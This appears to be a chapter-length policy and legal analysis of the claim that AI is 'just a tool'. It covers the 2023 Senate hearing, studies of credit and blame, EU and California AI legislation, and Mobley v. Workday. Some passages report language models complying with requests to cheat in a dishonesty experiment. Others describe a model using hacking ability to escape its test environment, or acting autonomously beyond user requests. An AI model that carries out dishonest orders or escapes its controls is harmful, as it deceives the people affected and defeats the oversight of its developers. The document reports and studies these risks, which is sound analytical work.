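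Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, said that "at its core, AI is just a tool," and that tools can serve different purposes. She therefore urged Congress to adopt "precision regulation", which would govern specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under it, the strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, companies would tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, and companies with high-risk systems would have to test them for bias and report the results. Graham asked whether an agency should regulate the technology, and she said she didn't think so. Her answer on licences was "some of them, potentially, yes."

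Her conclusion does not follow from her premise, since governments regulate cars as well as driving. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised a more practical objection. A person can ask the same AI system for a joke or for material to support an election fraud, so a regulator can't easily classify a general-purpose system by its use. Montgomery's approach works better for a system with one job, such as scoring loan applications. Her approach also gave no protection to the companies that use such systems. "AI is not a shield," she said. A company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied too heavily on an AI tool is responsible, she explained, just as if a person had made the decision.

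Marcus disputed the claim about control. He compared current systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", and said that even their makers did not entirely understand them. His main example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that outside developers had built soon after OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT. It let a language model use the internet and write source code with less step-by-step human direction. Marcus wanted a safety review, similar to the US regulator's review of new drugs, before any system reached something like 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He was particularly worried about systems that could order equipment or chemicals online.

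### Which version of the tool claim Altman made

The three witnesses agreed about little except the status claim, which none of them disputed.

| Assertion | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not a legal or moral agent | Implied by "not a creature" | Implied by "just a tool" | Not disputed |
| The system does what its user directs | Largely, for GPT-4 | AI systems are "within our control today" | Rejected |
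| The user, not the maker, answers for harm | No, both do | No, companies owe reasonable care | No, companies should be liable |
| Law should govern uses, not the technology | No, license powerful models | Yes, with some room for licences | No, review systems before wide release |

Altman claimed only that people control how they use GPT-4, which is less than claiming that GPT-4 does what they direct. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota gave an example of the difference. She had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, and it drafted one that sent voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. A user decides whether to request a tweet and whether to post it, but Klobuchar had not told the model to invent an address. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a tool whose users could check and change what it wrote. He added that OpenAI blocked some requests and could detect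 someone producing such tweets in bulk, so the company did not leave everything to the user.

Altman (2023) went further in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its technology, in large part because its systems were "still human-directed" and tried to follow users' instructions. User control explains unforeseen abuse better than unforeseen failure. A fraudster may direct a model to write a deceptive email, but a patient who asks about two medicines does not direct it to get their interaction wrong.

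Although Altman called AI a tool, he told Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois that companies like OpenAI "bear a lot of responsibility" for the tools they release, rather than placing it all on users. He said that users and the developers who build on those tools do too, and left the division of responsibility to a future liability framework. He also did not claim the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. When Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue AI companies, Altman asked whether they couldn't already do so, and said that clearer laws would be good.

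Altman therefore made the status claim and a qualified control claim, which was compatible with his request for licences. He told Hirono that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities, and not for what current models could do. A person can reasonably think that users control today's model and doubt that they will control its successors. Ordinary tools are not tested for whether they can escape, so Altman's proposed tests imply that he expected some future systems to stop behaving like ordinary tools. But the slogan was not limited to current models, so a listener who heard nothing else would not learn that he expected this.

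### From tools to workers

On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI systems would be "disastrous". This was close to the opposite of what he had requested in 2023, although he had raised a related worry then. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman answered that it might slow American companies so much that China moved ahead, or impose burdens that only large firms could bear. By 2025 he weighed these risks differently, and Congress had created neither the agency nor the licence. Calling AI a tool was consistent with both positions, so it is a poor guide to what a company wants from regulators.

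Companies were also starting to describe AI in other terms. In a blog post in January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had written in October 2024 of a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, the maker of most of the chips for advanced AI, rejected the word "tool" outright. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said in a speech in Washington on 28 October 2025, according to NVIDIA's published account. He described a shift "from tools to AI workers" that would create new forms of computing, jobs and industries.

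Huang's claim was about economics, not law. He was partly arguing for building more data centres, and that argument is stronger if AI does work that companies now pay people to do. An AI "worker" in this sense is not an employee and has no legal duties, so Huang can accept the status claim. His language fits the control claim less well, because employers value workers partly for deciding how to do a job. If a firm buys an "AI worker" to pay its suppliers and the system pays a fraudulent invoice, a seller that advertised the system's independence will find it harder to argue that the customer was directing every step.

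### An experiment on credit and blame

The choice between these vocabularies would matter more if it changed whom people hold responsible. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* Their study followed Christie's sale in October 2018 of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. Christie's had advertised the portrait as "not the product of a human mind", but a Parisian collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed it, apparently using code that a young programmer, Robbie Barrat, had adapted and put online. Barrat received none of the money, all of which went to Obvious.

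In a preliminary study, 127 online participants read about an AI system that helped make a valuable artwork. Participants held the system more responsible if they saw it as more humanlike than the median participant did. Their average responsibility rating was 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for the others. This was only a correlation, so the researchers then randomly assigned each of 320 new participants one of two descriptions.

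In the tool version, an artist named Alice planned the artwork, and software called ImageBrush carried out simple commands. In the agent version, Alice collaborated with SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" with minor help from her. Both versions also included a technologist who created the software, a curator who chose the image, and a crowd of people who had uploaded the photographs the software drew on. Some participants read that the work sold for $400,000, and others read that it broke copyright law and led to a $400,000 fine. Participants then rated everyone's responsibility and divided the money or the fine among the humans.

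Participants who read the agent version held the AI and the technologist more responsible and the artist less responsible. They also assigned a smaller share of the award or fine to the artist and a larger share to the technologist. By the reported statistics, the differences in responsibility were small to moderate, at about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the differences in money were somewhat larger. (The p-value of 0.0004 printed for the AI's responsibility rating does not match its test statistic, which implies about 0.005, but the result is still statistically significant.) The artist remained the most accountable person in both versions, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

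In this experiment, presenting the machine as an agent protected the person using it but exposed the person who built it, which differs somewhat from the scapegoat effect that Nissenbaum described. If the result holds in liability disputes, calling a product a tool helps its developer, and calling it an agent helps its user. A defence lawyer might choose Altman's phrase for this reason, but nothing in the hearing suggests that he did.

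The two stories differ in their facts as well as their wording, which weakens the result as evidence about wording. Alice plans the artwork in one and barely contributes in the other, so participants who gave her less credit in the second may have been judging what she did. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the software's agent-like behaviour from the humanlike language used to describe it. A cleaner test would give all participants the same record of what a system did and change only the label.

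Unlike these participants, jurors hear evidence about what the system did, hear lawyers on each side contest the description, and receive a judge's instructions on the law before they deliberate. The experiment gives some reason to think that an account of who planned and who merely helped would influence jurors, but much less reason to think that the word "tool" alone would. The experiment also concerned money and copyright, not death or injury.

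The 2023 hearing offers some anecdotal evidence of how the wording affected legislators. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that senators generally received Altman's remarks well, and Khanna's comment suggests that the phrase calmed at least one member of the House. But the word "tool" did not prevent Hirono or Graham from favouring strict regulation. Hirono called AI a "game-changing tool" while arguing that rules about its use would not be enough, and Graham wanted a licence for it.

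In a more recent experiment, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model personalized on their own earlier work, or without AI. Users of personalized models generally got more credit for good results than users of standard ones. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for bad results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for using any language model than for using none. The results suggest that the public does not consider using AI much of an excuse, though the experiment did not compare the words "tool" and "agent".

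Calling AI a collaborator does not have to relieve its user of responsibility either. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, a study of AI-generated art, distinguishes a tool framing from a collaborator framing, in which people and machines shape a work together. It treats the human as the main source of direction and accountability even in the collaborator framing.

Humanlike presentation may have a more direct effect on users. Epstein and colleagues describe earlier driving-simulator experiments by Adam Waytz and others, in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a human name and voice. In 2023, Altman told Blumenthal that users knew they had to check the models' answers but might become less careful as the models improved. If the word "tool" reminds people to check, that is a good reason to prefer it, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

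### When people tell a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what people do with a machine that follows their instructions. Its thirteen experiments varied how precisely people had to instruct the machine, which bears directly on the control claim, but did not vary what the machine was called.

In the first study, 597 people played a game that researchers often use to measure honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll in private, reports it, and earns one cent for each point reported, so she can earn more by lying. Each participant had ten rolls. One group reported its own results, and the other three delegated the reports to a machine in different ways.

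| How participants made their reports | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The researchers attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. People who write "if the die shows one, report six" cannot avoid knowing that they have ordered a lie, but if they turn a dial towards profit, they don't have to specify the lie themselves.

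The lowest figure warrants some caution because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" about 14 percent of the time. However, the main findings held when the researchers used the reported die rolls as a continuous measure of honesty, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The stakes were also small, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, so the exact percentages may not apply to a company deciding how to instruct a pricing system.

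In the third study, 390 people wrote ordinary instructions, like those people give to a chatbot, for both a human agent and a machine agent. The researchers found no evidence that participants requested more cheating from the machine. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some dishonesty. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they were paid to comply. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and the researchers found the same tendency in GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A further study tested the same questions in a more realistic setting, in which people could evade tax on their earnings.

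These results make Altman's remark about control less reassuring. When people asked for full cheating, the machines complied more reliably than the human agents did. A human employee who refuses a dishonest order protects other people from the employer, and a tool that carries out the order removes that protection. In the dial experiment, by contrast, the user gave no explicit order to be dishonest. She can fairly be held responsible for the goal she chose, but in a real dispute a claimant might struggle to prove that she intended the lie, and the developer could say that it only built the tool she used.

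The developer can still limit the cheating. Köbis and colleagues tested several guardrails on the language models and found that they usually reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The most effective was a strongly worded prohibition of the specific kind of cheating, added to the user's own instructions. It is also the hardest to apply widely, because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a prohibition, and a user who wants the machine to cheat has no reason to add one.

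## What AI companies told regulators about general-purpose systems

In 2023, IBM advised the Senate to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Companies had already been making a similar argument in Brussels. After the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, they spent much of the next three years arguing that the Act's duties should fall on whoever puts a general-purpose system to a risky use. A general-purpose system is one that can do many different tasks, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Companies later made much the same argument in California and Washington.

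### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The argument has a sound basis in economics. Following the American jurist Guido Calabresi, scholars of the economics of accidents generally want the law to put the cost of a harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. With AI, that is often the deployer. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into take-home instructions for patients. The hospital knows that people without medical training will follow the instructions, and it can have a nurse check every dose. The model's developer may not know that the hospital is using the model. To prevent dosing errors by itself, the developer might have to make the model refuse all questions about doses, and pharmacists and nursing students would lose a useful service.

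The same reasoning sometimes supports making the developer responsible. Suppose the model regularly confuses two drugs with similar names, and each of the 10,000 clinics that use it would have to spend $1,000 to catch the mistake. The clinics would spend $10 million in total, while the developer could correct the model for $1 million. The economic argument therefore supports use-based rules for harms that depend on context, but not for flaws in the model that affect every customer.

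### What companies asked for in Brussels

The Commission's first draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It classed software for ranking job applicants, but not spam filters, as high-risk and subject to strict requirements. General-purpose systems were hard to classify this way because they have no single purpose. CIPL (2021), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, asked for a clearer balance of responsibilities between providers, deployers and users of such systems. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, proposed in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that the original provider and the company adapting the system to a high-risk use should share the duties.

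In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU, proposed rules for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. OpenAI replied that September in a white paper for EU officials. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model, although it conceded that customers could use the model's capabilities in high-risk ways. For example, OpenAI would not support a customer who wanted GPT-3 to decide whether job applicants were eligible, but it might support one who wanted GPT-3 to suggest text for a job advertisement that a person would review before publication.

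This example is the most convincing case for regulating the use of a general-purpose system rather than the system itself. Both customers rely on the same ability to process text. A regulator who examined only GPT-3 could not tell which of them would cause harm, but the employer knows whether it is using the model to draft an advertisement or to reject applicants.

OpenAI's second argument concerned an exemption in the French draft. A developer could avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI objected that this would encourage developers to "turn a blind eye to potential risks", since a company that never looked for misuse would have no reason to expect any. It proposed to exempt developers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse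 and took reasonable measures against it. The objection was a good one, but OpenAI's solution gave developers continuing duties, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only uses need rules.

Critics thought the companies' lobbying was working. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised the Council and the European Parliament for postponing the question of how to regulate general-purpose AI. TIME later obtained OpenAI's white paper through a freedom of information request and reported, in an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that several amendments OpenAI had proposed appeared in the text that Parliament approved in June 2023. As OpenAI had wanted, that text no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, but it placed separate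 duties on the developers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data.

Google tried to narrow those duties during the final negotiations. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) recommended regulating general-purpose AI only where companies deployed it in high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. Google opposed using computing power as a measure of risk, arguing that two models trained with the same amount of computation would not be equally safe if only one had gone through careful data selection and continuous safety testing.

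That is a reasonable objection to a computing threshold but a poor argument for regulating only uses, because the two models differ in what their developers did before any customer used them. Google also wrote that "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities" drives risk, and it recommended performance tests similar to crash tests for cars. Carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car, however customers plan to use it. Google's disagreement with the legislators was narrower than its headline recommendation. It accepted that some models needed testing but wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, and it opposed compulsory testing by outsiders regardless of the risk.

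### How the AI Act divides the duties

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with duties at both levels. Suppose a software firm uses another company's language model to build a product that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it.

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data |
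| The same company, if its model is among the most capable | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| The software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the quality of data, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements before sale |
| The employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and inform workers and applicants |

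Most of the rules about hiring therefore fall on the two companies closest to the hiring, as OpenAI had wanted. If the employer instead uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the software firm's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then provide information to help, unless it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. That exception is a modest version of the exclusion OpenAI had asked for.

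The rules on systemic risk, however, are at odds with the claim that law should leave the technology alone, because they apply to the model itself, whatever its customers do with it. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the kind of threshold Google had opposed. A company can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can add models below the threshold on other grounds. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand government fact sheet, explains that free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the transparency duties but not from those on copyright and training data.

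The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that Google and OpenAI would sign it and that Meta refused. The high-risk rules were due a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them. The model developer would then have enforceable duties before the employer in the hiring example. The Act does not specify who compensates a rejected applicant, and the new product liability directive does not cover discrimination.

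### Motors, modified cars and California's SB 1047

In California, the same disagreement was about catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then in existence. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and assess whether a model could cause "critical harm" before releasing it. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

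The California Chamber of Commerce complained on behalf of a coalition of trade associations that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". It added that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm". The second claim does not follow from the first, because a state could regulate only medical uses of AI and still hold developers liable for faulty medical software.

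Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made the best-known comparison when he likened AI models to electric motors. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) wrote that a motor is a technology, and that it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He also argued that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. Ng concluded, citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that safety is a property of applications and not of models.

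Others compared models to cars. According to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*, Anjney Midha of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill amounted to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told the same reporter that the law should treat a harmful AI model like a car whose seat belts failed. Midha's comparison fits cases where a user deliberately removes a model's safeguards, while Banafa's fits cases where the safeguards never worked.

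The critics exaggerated what the bill would have done. Wiener said it covered only the most catastrophic harms, and the final version required developers to take reasonable care, as negligence law does. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig noted in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) that the bill required no licence and did not make companies strictly liable even if a catastrophe occurred. A motor manufacturer that took reasonable care would have had little to fear from such a law.

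The opponents had a better argument about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The June version of the bill left the original developer responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with about a third of the computation that made a model subject to the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range of changes. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had said that a customer could begin to change a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported total.

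Supporters of California's AI safety bill concluded instead that if anyone can cheaply undo a model's safeguards once its weights are public, the developer has to find out what the model can do before publishing them. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale. The developer's terms forbade this, but the model was already public and "we can never go back". Employees of leading AI companies, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), called it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm.

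### Dangers that arise before anyone deploys a model

The risk in OpenAI's hiring example depends on the application, but the ability to break into computer systems can be dangerous before a developer offers the model to anyone. A model that can find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them might use this ability to get out of its test environment, or criminals might steal its weights and run it themselves.

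No deployer has chosen a use in either case, so a law that governs only deployment would apply to nobody. Security teams also need this ability to find and repair the same flaws, so the danger alone does not justify a ban. But it does justify duties on the developer, even under the economic argument for use-based rules, because only the developer can isolate the test, protect the weights and decide whether to release the model.

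Ng's motor analogy fits this case poorly because a motor cannot leave the factory on its own or teach its owner to build the rest of the bomb. Governments also regulate some general-purpose materials before anyone has chosen a use for them, including explosives, which have legitimate uses in mining and demolition.

SB 1047 addressed both the misuse of models and harmful actions by models themselves. Its definition of a safety incident included theft or escape of a model's weights, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Bengio and his co-signatories similarly warned about misuse and about companies' work on agents that could take significant actions without human direction. An exemption for harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model treated the model purely as a means to someone else's end. The Assembly committee narrowed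 that exemption because it worried that the bill might not cover a robot's stabbing spree if the robot's creator could have used a knife instead.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill did not take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He was arguing for regulating how AI is used, and the veto gave the companies much of what they had asked for.

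But Newsom's other main reason was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. If that is right, the state should examine the capabilities of more models rather than stop examining them. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act.

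Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and a year later he signed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Wiener's office said the law turned voluntary safety commitments by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal requirements. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted the kind of threshold he had criticised. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report their findings when they release a new model. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of serious danger.

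Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, large developers have also had to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Internal use involves no outside deployer, so this duty makes sense only if a model can be dangerous before release. But SB 53 is weaker than the vetoed bill because it relies mainly on disclosure, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and gives victims no new right to sue a developer.

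### What a developer can see

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, asked companies for comments on AI accountability, including audits and other checks. Google recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which a central agency would advise the existing regulators of medicine, banking and other sectors, rather than a single department for AI. In its March 2024 report, the NTIA favoured independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems, and recommended further work on how existing liability rules should apply.

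The companies' later submissions focus more on what developers can know. Google (2024) wrote in a comment to the NTIA on openly released models that upstream developers "cannot verify the end uses" of their models. This is largely true of openly released models, because anyone can download the weights and run them on a private computer.

In March 2025 Google extended the point beyond open models in its response to the Trump administration's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Google (2025) argued that regulation should focus on specific applications, since autocorrect does not pose the same risks as software in an emergency room. It also said that in many cases a developer "has little to no visibility or control" over how others use its model, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Google concluded that developers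 should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", as quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, but should give deployers the documentation they need. Platformer objected that Google would then escape responsibility if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

How much a developer can see of its model's use depends on how it supplies the model. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that it deployed GPT-3 through an application programming interface, a connection that lets customers use a model while it runs on the developer's computers. This allowed OpenAI to review sign-ups, apply technical controls and stop repeated abuse. A developer with that kind of access cannot fairly claim that it is unable to see how customers use its model. It may still have good reasons to look less closely, since a hospital would not want an AI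 company reading its patients' records. Even when a developer cannot see individual uses, it may be able to foresee the type of harm.

Other groups argued that new rules were mostly unnecessary. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group, told the White House that existing laws already cover most AI-related harms because they apply whatever technology is involved. It warned that rules aimed at AI could prohibit beneficial uses while missing actual harms. Its argument about existing laws is persuasive for lending and hiring, where discrimination is already illegal, but less so for a stolen or escaped model, because existing law mostly punishes the person who misuses the model and has few requirements for what the developer should test beforehand.

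### Bills to protect developers or expose them

Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 proposed nearly opposite rules for AI developers' liability. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients, if the developers publish certain technical information about the products and their limitations. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. In September, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, who had both questioned Altman in 2023, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings.

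Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, and the patient is injured. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had met the act's conditions would be immune, and the patient would have to sue the doctor. Under the AI LEAD Act, she could sue the developer and argue that a reasonable alternative design would have caught the error. That act would also hold a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act gives the doctor more reason to check the dose, while the AI LEAD Act gives the developer more reason to fix the error, which it can do for every doctor at once. Congress passed neither bill in 2025.

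In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. An Illinois bill from the same year, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, went further. It would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill's definition of critical harm included a model acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Developers could therefore be immune even where no user had directed the harm. The usual reason for protecting toolmakers, that the person who misused the tool should be held responsible, would not apply in such cases.

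## Mobley v. Workday: when hiring software counts as the employer's agent

US law already has one way to hold a software company liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. The main federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants argue that a company selling screening software can be such an agent. Workday answers that it supplied a tool and that its customers made the decisions. A federal judge in California let the case go ahead in July 2024, but no court has yet decided who is right.

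### A hundred applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and according to his complaint, all of them rejected him. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

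Mobley filed a charge in June 2021 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, and the agency dismissed it in November 2022, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued in February 2023, naming Workday and none of the employers. That made some sense, because one rejection is weak evidence about any single employer, but all hundred rejections involved Workday's platform.

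He accused Workday of intentional discrimination and of causing a disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. He alleged that the software had learned from biased data and that personality tests on the platform would screen out people with depression.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), an employment law blog, Mobley had not said whether the software screened applicants using the employer's criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. Much of the case has since depended on that question.

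### "Like customers who purchase Microsoft Word"

In a 2025 brief, Workday compared its customers to people who buy Microsoft Word. It said they all get the same product, choose which features to turn on, and can ignore anything the AI features report. It also said that customers can open every application and decide whom to hire, while Workday has no access to the applications. In one of its examples, an employer sets the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate. An applicant who gives that answer might be rejected immediately, even though the employer chose the rule and no AI was involved.

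Workday made the control claim and inferred the user-responsibility claim from it. The relocation example answers the Unum email well, because a rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a machine sent it but not whose criteria the machine applied. But the example is a poor answer to Candidate Skills Match. According to Workday's description in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), this feature uses AI to extract skills from a job posting and an application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The employer decides whether to turn the feature on, but Workday's software works out the grade.

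### Why Workday could be an agent

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) gives Lin's reasons for letting the amended complaint proceed. Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted the argument that it was an agent of employers, so she did not need to decide whether it was also an indirect employer.

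These laws define an employment agency as one that regularly "procures" employees for employers, and Lin read "procures" to mean finds. Mobley had found the openings himself on sites such as LinkedIn and encountered Workday only after deciding to apply. Screening people who have already applied is a different service, so she dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency for good.

Several appeals courts have decided whether a company is an employer's agent in discrimination cases by asking whether the employer delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as hiring, firing or providing benefits. Lin's main example was a 1982 case about an outside administrator that calculated pensions using mortality tables, which led to higher payments for men. The administrator was liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it, and the appeals court did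 not ask how it calculated them. Lin wrote that if Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

She applied the same test to hiring. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the rejection of applicants and the choice of who would advance to an interview. His claim had some support from Workday's website, which advertised software that could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin concluded that, on these allegations, the software was taking part in the decision rather than "implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

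Most software vendors do not meet this test. Suppose an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty. The employer has discriminated, but the company that made the spreadsheet is not its agent, because the employer decided whom to exclude and the program only sorted a column. An email provider that delivers the rejections doesn't choose who gets them. In 2025 Lin confirmed that Workday would also not be liable as an agent where its software applied only criteria the employer had selected, as with the relocation rule. The same platform can therefore be a mere tool for one employer and make Workday the agent of another that has switched on the AI grades.

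Lin thus accepted part of the tool claim. A vendor whose product does only what the employer directs is not responsible for the employer's discrimination. But the vendor has to show that the product works that way, not just call it a tool.

### The secret filter

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer conceded that an employer who did not know about the filter could not be sued for intentional discrimination. On Workday's reading of the law, the vendor would not be covered either. It appeared to Lin that nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination, and she called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address".

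The imaginary vendor knows what its product does and chose to make it that way, so it is clear whom to blame, unlike in the responsibility gap that Matthias described. The gap here would come entirely from reading the word "agent" too narrowly. It would also be smaller than it first appears, because a rejected graduate could still sue the employer for disparate impact, even if the employer did not know about the filter. But under Title VII, the main federal law against race discrimination in employment, she could not recover the compensatory and punitive damages that are reserved for intentional discrimination, and the vendor that built the filter might pay nothing.

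Workday also relied on a 1993 appeals decision that supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin found that Workday had raised the point too late, and that the decision would not have helped it anyway. The appeals court had wanted to spare individuals with limited resources, and had assumed that employers keep their supervisors under tight control. Workday is a large company, and nobody alleged that its customers controlled it tightly.

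### The company is the agent

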